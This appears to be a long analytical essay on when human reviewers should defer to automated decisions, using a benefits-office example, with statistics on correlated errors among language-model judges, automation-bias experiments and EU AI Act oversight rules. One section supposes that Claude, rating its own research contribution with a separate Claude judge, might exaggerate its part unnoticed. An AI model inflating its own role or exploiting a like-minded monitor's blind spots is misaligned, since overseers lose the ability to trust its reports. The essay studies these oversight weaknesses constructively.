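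A blind check is difficult to classify because the clerk decides before she sees the mark. On Zagzebski's condition, the authority's belief about this claim replaces the clerk's own reasons, but she doesn't yet know the system's answer, so she has nothing to defer to. On Keren's account, her reason comes from the system's trustworthiness, so she could have it as soon as she knows that the system has marked the claim, whatever the mark is.

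The claimant doesn't have to share the clerk's trust, so she can appeal however we interpret preemptive reasons. She may even have good grounds for distrusting an accurate system. Paaßen and colleagues describe a health insurer that uses a certified system to predict illness and set premiums. A customer may reasonably distrust the system because the insurer gains from overestimating her risk, even if it doesn't do so.

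The audit is the hardest case. It doesn't conflict with the verdict reading, because it tests whether clerks should follow the marks, which the system doesn't consider when it assesses a claim. On the inquiry reading, though, someone who trusted the system couldn't do the item checks an audit needs, so she could never find out for herself whether her trust was justified. This seems a good reason to reject the inquiry reading as a general account, even if it is sound advice for a clerk who can't read a file without meddling.

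On the motive reading, the problem is one of timing. Keren thinks trust-based beliefs need an independent ground, which an audit can supply, but he also holds that someone who insists on re-examining her grounds for trust is not fully trusting. So a supervisor who trusted the system in January but orders a new audit in June because she is worried no longer fully trusts it, at least until the results arrive. The office can keep relying on the marks in the meantime, and if the results are good, she will have better grounds for trusting the system than she had in January.

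## Can a checker who is less accurate than the system still improve the result?

Even if the clerk is not allowed to act on what she finds in a file, she can note that she disagrees with the mark, and somebody else can act on her note. This can help even if she makes three times as many mistakes as the system.

### Ten thousand claims

Suppose the office handles 10,000 claims a year. The system is right on 95% of them, and the clerk, who checks every claim blind, is right on 85%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so she is right on 85% of the claims whether or not the system gets them right. The claims then divide as follows.

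| | Clerk right | Clerk wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 8,075 | 1,425 |
| **System wrong** | 425 | 75 |

If the office always follows the system, it decides 9,500 claims correctly. If it always follows the clerk, it decides 8,500 correctly. The system and the clerk disagree on 1,850 claims, and the system is right on 1,425 of those, or 77%. So the track-record argument is correct that the clerk shouldn't overturn marks based only on her own reading.

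But those 1,850 claims include 425 of the system's 500 errors. Suppose the office sends them to an experienced caseworker, who gets 98% of them, or 1,813, right. With the 8,075 that the clerk and the system both got right, the office now has 9,888 correct decisions, 388 more than if it had deferred to the system.

The clerk's view should not settle a claim, but it can show which claims need another look. If the caseworker reviewed 1,850 random claims instead, she would come across only about 93 of the system's errors, and the gain would be about 55. Even if she decided all 10,000 claims herself with 98% accuracy, she would get only 9,800 right. The combined procedure does better because when the clerk and the system agree, they are right 99% of the time.

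The caseworker could be less accurate and still help, as long as she is right on more than 77% of the disputed claims. If a second clerk as accurate as the first decided them instead, with errors independent of the first clerk's and the system's, the office would get about 9,648 claims right. However, disputed claims are probably harder than average, so the office can't assume that someone who is right on 98% of all claims will do as well on these. The procedure is also laborious, taking 11,850 readings to gain 388 correct decisions, or about 30 for each.

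Preemptionism could still be right about which answer the clerk should accept. When she disagrees with a mark, the chance that it is right falls from 95% to 77%, which still favors accepting it. But if the mark replaced all her reasons, she would be as confident in the disputed marks as in the others, and would have no reason to want a second look at them.

In Weatherson's terms, the mark does not screen off her judgement, because she disagrees with 85% of the wrong marks but only 15% of the right ones. It would screen off her judgement if she disagreed with both equally often. She can still defer to the mark once she sees it, because the office needs only a record of what she concluded beforehand.

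### What shared errors cost

Suppose 1,000 of the claims are hard for both the clerk and the system, perhaps because the payslips are smudged. The system is right on 98% of the easy claims and 68% of the hard ones, and the clerk on 88% and 58%. The system is still 95% accurate overall and the clerk 85%, but they are now both wrong on 156 claims instead of 75, and the gain falls from about 388 to about 310.

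The loss is much greater if the clerk sees the mark first and drops four in five of her disagreements, whether or not she was right. She then raises only 370 disputes, which include 85 of the system's errors, and the gain falls to about 78. Her manager could easily miss this, because her own decisions have improved. She has dropped 1,140 mistaken disagreements and only 340 correct ones, so her accuracy has risen from 85% to 93%. She also agrees with the system on 96% of claims, up from about 82%. That may look reassuring, but 415 of the agreed claims are now wrong instead of 75. (The four in five is only an assumption. Experiments on people who see the output first give a better idea of how far reviewers follow it.)

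The office might replace the clerk with a second system that is also right on 95% of claims. If the two systems' errors were independent, the second would expose 475 of the first's 500 errors. If it shared 300 of those errors (60%), it would expose only 200, fewer than the clerk's 425, although it is much more accurate than she is.

| Checker | System errors exposed | Claims sent to the caseworker | Right in the end |
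|---|---|---|---|
| **Clerk, independent errors** | 425 | 1,850 | 9,888 |
| **Clerk, with some claims hard for both** | 344 | 1,688 | 9,810 |
| **Clerk who sees the mark first** | 85 | 370 | 9,578 |
| **Second system, independent errors** | 475 | 950 | 9,956 |
| **Second system, 60% of errors shared** | 200 | 400 | 9,692 |

When the second system disagrees with the first, the first is wrong half the time, compared with 23% of the time when the clerk disagrees. An office with few caseworkers might prefer the second system for that reason, but 300 wrong decisions would go through undisputed.

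### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Researchers have measured shared errors most thoroughly in language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

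Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and measured how often the wrong answers matched, so their 60% is not comparable to the 60% in the example. When the only answers are "eligible" and "ineligible", two wrong answers always match. Their figure would matter more to an office whose system calculates an amount, because the checker and the system could both be wrong but give different amounts, which would still cause a dispute.

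Two accurate models will often agree because both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this with a measure that is zero when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. The paper sorts 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compares each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes overlapped more among the more accurate models.

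Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (the partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65). One judge marked a smaller model from its own family 71% correct and a rival 67%, although the rival had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the test and the smaller model 41%.

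More recent models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of responses and asked which response in each pair was better. The models were right on 91–93% of the pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no association and 1 means that two models err on exactly the same pairs. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In the benefits office example, the two systems assumed to share 60% of their errors have an error correlation of about 0.58, which is realistic for at least one kind of task.

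Weaker models' errors were much less correlated with those of the leading models. Hossain and colleagues tested five small open models that were right on only 66% of the pairs on average, and found a correlation of only 0.07. At these rates, in 10,000 comparisons, a second leading model would expose about 320 of the first one's 800 errors, while a weak model would expose about 440. But the weak model would disagree with the first on about 3,480 comparisons in all, against about 650 for the second leading model, so somebody would have many more disagreements to settle.

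The weak models were less helpful as voters. A panel of six leading models and five weak ones was right on 91.5% of the pairs by majority vote, while the three leading models alone were right on 93.3%. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3% against 68.0%. So adding weaker judges to a vote sometimes helps, but the office can't rely on it.

Large panels can also contain much less information than the number of judges suggests. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, one common estimate of how many independent judges they are worth is:

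n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The average correlation between models was 0.391, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some items were hard for all the models, but this explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

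*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which is closer to the office's work, reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%. So when the majority was wrong, at least one model almost always had the right answer, but counting votes couldn't show when a dissenting model was right.

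Using a different kind of automated judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with "decision models", which are cheaper and faster. The two kinds made correlated errors, and passing cases from one to the other brought only small gains.

Some of the measured overlap may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key is wrong about an item, every judge who gets it right is marked wrong, and they all seem to have made the same mistake. This matters most for accurate judges. If a judge appears to be wrong on 8% of items and the key is wrong on 3%, over a third of the judge's apparent errors may be errors in the key. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the reference answers at random hardly affected the correlation among their weaker models, but this doesn't show that the same holds for the leading ones. Kohli's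 key was the majority view of 100 people, and the test deliberately included items on which those people disagreed.

### When Claude rates Claude's work

Sometimes an organisation uses only the system itself to judge the system's work. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. To lead a task, Claude must be able to complete most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

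A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude judge rated how automated they were.

The separate judge may share many of the investigating Claude's errors. If Claude tends to overlook guidance that researchers give each other in conversation, the investigating Claude may exaggerate its own part in a task, and the judging Claude may miss this. Claude might instead underrate its part. A constant bias would cast more doubt on the 26% than on the rise since February, if Anthropic rated both months the same way. People who had not seen Claude's ratings could test for bias by rating a random sample of the tasks themselves.

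Raj reports that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, which is a related question, but it did not assess the index. METR had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff, and estimated that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this estimate used Anthropic's own version of a benchmark index. So METR reached its own conclusions, but a flaw in Anthropic's measurements could have affected them.

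The outside review was still useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. Other people can't easily check METR's conclusions, though. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, because it could help other developers go faster.

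### Who knows the right answers?

The arithmetic for the benefits office assumed that the right answers were known, but the office has to find them out. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes a circular problem for people who build AI to detect misinformation. They can't know that the items the AI selects are misinformation unless they know that its selection process is reliable, and they can't know that the process is reliable unless they know that the items are misinformation.

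The office has the same problem if its audit uses answers that depend on the system. Suppose a caseworker who is right on 98% of claims decides a sample of them again. If she decides blind and her errors are independent, she will agree with the system on about 93.2% of the claims. That is slightly below the system's true accuracy of 95% because her own mistakes count against it. If she sees the system's marks first and drops four in five of her disagreements, she will agree with it on about 98.6%, and the audit will show an error rate of 1.4% instead of the true 5%. If she accepted every mark, the system would score 100%. An office that trusted the system because of such an audit would be in much the same position as Keren's two doctors.

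Kim and colleagues found a similar distortion when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. Models less accurate than the one that supplied the key scored too high, especially if they came from the same company, while more accurate models scored too low because they got no credit for being right where the key was wrong.

Agreement between two judges can't show how accurate they are. Two judges who agree on 96% of claims might each be 98% accurate and never make the same mistake, or they might each be 78% accurate and both be wrong on the same 20% of claims.

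With three judges there is a way round this, provided that their errors are independent. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating judges' error rates without knowing the right answers. In a simple version of the problem, each judge does better than chance and is equally accurate on eligible and ineligible claims. If two judges have accuracies a and b, and they agree on a proportion A of claims, then:

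2A − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

Three judges give three such equations, enough to work out all three accuracies. Suppose the system, the clerk and the caseworker each decide every claim independently. The system agrees with the clerk on 81.5% of claims and with the caseworker on 93.2%, and the clerk and the caseworker agree on 83.6%. The only accuracies that fit are 95% for the system, 85% for the clerk and 98% for the caseworker.

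Suppose the second system, which shares 60% of the first one's errors, replaces the caseworker, and the clerk's errors are independent of both systems' errors. The two systems then agree on 96% of claims, and the clerk agrees with each on 81.5%. From these rates, the equations estimate that each system is 98% accurate and the clerk 83%, although the true figures are 95% and 85%, because the method treats the systems' shared mistakes as evidence of their accuracy. The office can therefore use this method only if it knows that the errors are independent, and it can hardly know that without the right answers to some claims.

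Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of true answers an evaluation needs. This holds however one corrects the judge's bias. If an audit would otherwise need experts to decide 1,000 claims, it would still need them to decide at least 500.

The office needs some answers that don't depend on the system, such as those from employers' payroll records or from caseworkers who decide without seeing the system's answer. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate both how accurate judges are and which mistakes they share. The office's set should include claims on which the clerk and the system agree, because errors they share never lead to a dispute. A random sample of 400 agreed claims should contain about four mistakes if their errors are independent, but about 17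 if the clerk has been dropping four in five of her disagreements.

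## What do reviewers do when the machine has answered first?

Suppose two clerks each pass a wrong mark without opening the file. The first believes that the system judges these claims better than she does, so she shouldn't go by her own reading. The second has no view about the system. She had passed sixty marks since lunch and pressed the button before reading the sixty-first. Only the first clerk is treating the mark as a preemptive reason.

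Psychologists would say both clerks show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without adequately using other available information. But *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to distinguish them, arguing that a person who oversees a system needs self-control as well as enough knowledge, the right intentions and the power to intervene. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lack self-control because so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. Shorter shifts might help the clerk who presses the button too soon, but they won't change her colleague's beliefs about the system.

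A third clerk might open the file, weigh the mark along with the payslips, and reach the same wrong answer. An experimenter who records only the final answers can't tell the three clerks apart, so she has to change something else and see which of them respond.

| What the experimenter changes | Clerk with a preemptive reason | Clerk who weighs everything | Clerk who isn't attending |
|---|---|---|---|
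| **Pays more for correct answers** | Still follows the mark | Checks more, if it's worth the effort | May start attending |
| **Reduces the workload** | Still follows the mark | Checks more, because checking costs less | Checks more |
| **Strengthens contrary evidence that the system has processed** | Still follows the mark | Follows it less often | Doesn't notice |
| **Adds contrary evidence that the system never had** | Uses it, if her reason has a narrow scope | Uses it | Doesn't notice |
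| **Announces that the system has been failing** | Stops deferring | Gives the mark less weight | May carry on from habit |

Even these changes won't always distinguish the first two clerks. A clerk who weighs everything may believe that the payslips add no evidence once she knows the mark, and she will then follow the mark however strongly the payslips seem to contradict it. The experimenter would have to ask her why she followed it.

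### From the cockpit to the mammogram

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in systems that advise doctors, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. The review's clearest example is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

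When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced.

The radiologists had some reason to trust the system after it got ten mammograms in a row right. A system that was right only 70% of the time, as this one was on the last forty, would do that less than 3% of the time. On any theory, it also makes sense for beginners to defer more than experts. But we can't tell from the results whether the beginners set their own readings aside, gave them less weight than the system's, or barely made any.

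### Doctors who knew that the advice could be wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received unmodified recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

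Assessors who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Doctors who received unmodified advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the first-choice diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the faulty cases was about 28 points. However, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group that worked without advice. Some of the gap may therefore exist because the second group missed out on helpful advice, rather than because it gave up correct diagnoses.

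The doctors were free to ignore ChatGPT and had learned that it makes mistakes, so ignorance probably doesn't explain why they followed its advice. They might have thought it was better at diagnosis than they were, or they might have been hurrying through six cases in 75 minutes. The trial didn't vary the time allowed, so it didn't test whether hurrying mattered.

Another experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), tested people who assess tissue samples with AI help and found automation bias at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make the bias more frequent, though it seemed to make people follow wrong outputs more closely when the bias occurred. This is slight evidence that workload isn't the whole explanation, but there were few cases of bias, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. But *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports an earlier analysis in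 which people skipped verification more when they had a lot to think about.

A low rate of harm can also be misleading when the system is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made an error by adopting the AI system's wrong output in only 12 of 5,264 assisted observations, or 0.2%. But the system was wrong only 120 times, so the pathologists made this error in about one in ten of the cases where they could have.

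### Following advice that is nearly always wrong

Following good advice is usually sensible, so it is hard to tell when someone is following it too readily. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, addressed this problem by making the advice almost always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them.

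In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could ask an AI system declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the next experiment, people without AI were right 28% of the time and people with access to it were right 10% of the time, yet access raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9.

The researchers also paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. When they reminded people of this before every question, people asked the AI for advice on 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27. Their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, and they declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically. Without these payments, people declined to answer 1% of the time, compared with 35% without AI.

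The effect of money counts against preemption. Someone with a preemptive reason not to guard against the system's mistakes shouldn't become more careful for ten cents. Keren could reply that the payments made these people trust the system less, but that would mean their trust was very sensitive to small sums. Most of them also had little idea of the answers to begin with, so it is unclear what the advice replaced. But the fall in accuracy from 28% to 10% suggests that some people gave up an answer they would otherwise have got right.

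For a benefits office, the lack of "don't know" answers may matter as much as the wrong answers, because a clerk who feels she knows the answer won't pass the claim to someone else.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong and secretly varied whether an AI assistant gave correct answers. Across three experiments, the 1,372 participants chose to consult the assistant on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than with no assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

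In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost reports that this group rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for those without the bonus and feedback. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more followed it more, as Keren would expect. But people who scored lower on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone likes to think hard, followed it more too, which suggests that saving effort was also a reason.

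Feedback seems to matter more than experience. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five science and logic questions with a language model. In the first two experiments, the model argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four questions. Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation came to follow the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-right model persuaded participants 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48% of the time.

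Reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. They had not waited for the track record that Raz's argument requires. A benefits clerk is mostly like the people who got no feedback, since nobody tells her which of yesterday's marks were wrong.

### Giving good advice too little weight

Reviewers also often make the opposite mistake, giving the machine's answer too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, reports an experiment in which AI predictions didn't always improve professional radiologists' performance, although information about the patient's context did. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own readings, even though both came partly from the same evidence.

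Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease before anyone looks at the scan. A radiologist's reading puts the chance at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. An AI system puts it at 90%, or 9 to 1, after using all the evidence she can see and using it better than she did, so she should accept 90%. If she instead treats the two readings as independent, she multiplies their odds and gets 9 to 4, or 69%. If she also gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight, by taking the square root of its odds, she gets 3 to 4, or 43%, and concludes that the patient probably doesn't have the disease.

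When the radiologist and the AI agree, the same confusion makes her too confident. Radiologists apparently do the double counting that worried Raz and Grundmann. The researchers concluded that unless someone can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. Moehring has since suggested in an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that developers could train AI tools to concentrate on information people aren't already using.

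In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) again found that people gave the AI's input too little weight. They attribute this more to people's overconfidence in their own information than to doubts about the AI. But the same people also examined the evidence less carefully when the AI was confident, while still giving too much weight to what they thought it showed.

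*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 doctors that may be another example of neglected advice. Doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone brought many such comparisons together in a 2024 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, it found that where the AI is better than people at a task, its help may slightly improve their decisions, but adding people tends to make the AI's decisions less accurate. Citing other papers, In-Mind adds that people and AI together rarely do better than the AI alone. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) offers a partial explanation. Even if a person's confidence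 and a system's confidence each match how often they are right, this doesn't show which of them to follow when they disagree. The paper suggests that one of them might do better to look only for the other's obvious errors.

Later results mostly fit this picture. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), a fact-checking study, participants with AI advice were right 66% of the time, averaged across all versions of the task, against 70% for the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a more recent review by Wang and colleagues, in which doctors with a language model did better on average than doctors without one on several measures, though the size of the benefit varied and many of the studies had a substantial risk of bias. This finding is compatible with the others, because doctors with a model can do better than doctors without one and still do worse than the model alone.

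But these studies score the final answer a person gives after seeing the AI's, so they don't measure what an office would gain by having her answer separately and sending the disagreements to a caseworker.

### What helps?

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found no clear advantage in asking doctors to judge a case before seeing the AI's opinion. They had 70 US doctors work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw its opinion first, and others gave theirs first. In both groups GPT-4 then compared the two opinions and criticised the diagnoses. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final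 diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave theirs first (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

When the doctors went first, though, GPT-4 received their answers. In a sample of those cases, all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses reappeared in GPT-4's supposedly independent opinion 48% of the time, compared with 3% when GPT-4 went first. GPT-4 had apparently copied the doctors, who had answered without seeing its opinion. An office that wants independent judgements must therefore hide the clerk's answer from the system as well as the system's answer from the clerk.

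Confidence displays have done better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

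The trial can't show how much of this came from the traffic light and how much from the general accuracy figure. If most of it came from the light, the doctors may have become better at choosing when to defer without improving at finding mistakes themselves. That would still help patients, but a shared error could turn the light green for a wrong recommendation.

According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), adding explanations to AI recommendations doesn't appear to reduce over-reliance and may have increased it in some studies. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

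In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) suggest that the written reasoning many language models now display could make matters worse. They argue that people see a model as something that could have judgement because its reasoning looks like human thought, and that people who also think the model superior to themselves have a motive to defer to it. They recommend against showing users a model's reasons. The paper is conceptual and reports no new data, so it doesn't establish that displayed reasoning causes deference.

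Some evidence suggests that doctors can use a model's displayed reasoning to reject its answer. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors rejected a model's reasoning in 50 cases because it was circular or contained made-up claims. In 49 of those cases, they also did not rank its final answer first. Seeing the reasoning doesn't help when bad reasoning looks good, and the doctors still trusted about a quarter of the model's wrong outputs.

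Training is harder to assess because the trial in Pakistan had no untrained group. The trained doctors still did worse with faulty advice, but they might have done even worse without the course. Feedback has the clearest support, from Jones and colleagues, but someone must know the right answers to provide it.

### Preemption, weighing or neither?

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), doctors followed an AI system's advice more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Reviewers who let an output replace their own reasons every time would follow right and wrong advice equally. The 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw the system's answer with its sources, rated whether the sources supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted the system's answer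 64% of the time when they had been wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they had been right and it was wrong.

The sources made a large difference:

| | Changed to the system's answer when it was right | Gave up a right answer when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor thought a source supported it** | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| **Doctor thought no source supported it** | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

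These doctors weren't deferring blindly. They might have weighed a supportive source as extra evidence, or treated the system as an authority only when it seemed to have a source behind it. We can't tell which from the experiment. The researchers also didn't assign supportive sources at random, so we can't rule out that doctors who were already persuaded rated the sources more generously.

The best sign of real preemption comes from an earlier study quoted by Lack and colleagues. When an AI system's explanation conflicted with known medical facts, some participants commented that "the model must know something I don't". They had noticed the conflict, so they weren't inattentive. They assumed that the system's explanation already accounted for what they knew. Grundmann recommends much the same assumption about experts. But only some participants in one study said this, and people can also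 conclude that someone else probably knows more by weighing the evidence.

Neither theory describes reviewers well in general. Money, feedback and the look of a source all change how often people follow a machine, although a strict preemptive reason would exclude at least the money. But people also weigh evidence poorly when they follow machines with no track record, count the same evidence twice, or overrate their own readings. The fact-checkers who made less effort when the AI was confident might have been deferring to it or sensibly saving time, but neither explains why they then gave its prediction too little weight.

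A better test would use a system with a good audited record and give reviewers claims that include contrary documents of varying strength. The experimenter would tell reviewers which documents the system had processed, vary their pay for accuracy, and ask them to explain their decisions. Reviewers would be behaving much as Grundmann advises if they followed the system's mark over any contrary document it had processed, however strong, abandoned the mark when a strong document had not been processed, and decided the same way regardless of pay. The experiments so far have varied only one or two of these things at a time.

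## What does the law ask of a person who reviews an automated result?

The clerk and her office also have legal duties, whatever she thinks of the system. A law could forbid, permit or require her to let a mark replace her own judgement. The EU's rules mostly permit it, although they forbid it for some biometric identifications and may give the claimant extra rights when it happens. An English rule about computer evidence, which applies to courts, comes closest to requiring something like it.

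### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, including many in education, credit and public services. A system that marks benefit claims would normally be one of them. Under Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives in its amended form, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. (A provider is usually the company that develops the system.) As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

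- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to override its output
- stop the system safely

The clerk could have all these abilities and never open a file, but she couldn't override a mark if her office ordered her to follow every one. Article 26 also requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. So the Act seems to let her choose to defer, but makes it hard for her office to require it.

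The clerk also can't decide whether to defer just by being aware of automation bias. The Act describes this bias as a tendency to rely on output automatically or too much. A clerk who defers because a good audit showed that the system judges ordinary wage claims better than she does is doing neither. But she should doubt her agreement with a mark she has already seen. If she reads a payslip after seeing "ineligible" and thinks it supports a refusal, the mark may have influenced her reading.

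Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. However accurate the system is, the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The benefit of a second person depends on how independently the two people work. Suppose each of them, working alone, would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm 40 out of 1,000 false matches. If the second person sees the first one's answer and half the time accepts it without checking the match, both will confirm 120. EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second person as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match may do a great deal of harm.

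None of these duties applies yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, moved the date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These uses include public benefits and remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products covered by other safety laws.

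### Can anyone enforce awareness?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 appears to be the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They found nothing in its drafting history to explain why it names only automation bias, and they doubt that regulators can easily enforce the duty.

Awareness is a mental state, but courts already prove mental states such as criminal intent. A regulator might cite overseers' biased decisions as evidence that the provider failed to make them aware. But a single wrong decision rarely shows bias, since the overseer might have made the same mistake without the system. Psychologists usually need many decisions and an experiment to show it, and re-enacting an office's work in this way would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts will have to rely on expert witnesses for now. These experts could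 examine what the overseers had been told, or look for signs of inattention in the timing of their decisions.

If the clerk passed sixty marks at four seconds each, an expert could reasonably conclude that she hadn't read the files. But he couldn't tell whether she had stopped paying attention or believed that the system's judgement should replace hers. In the second case, she might understand automation bias well and still think the system was right more often than she was.

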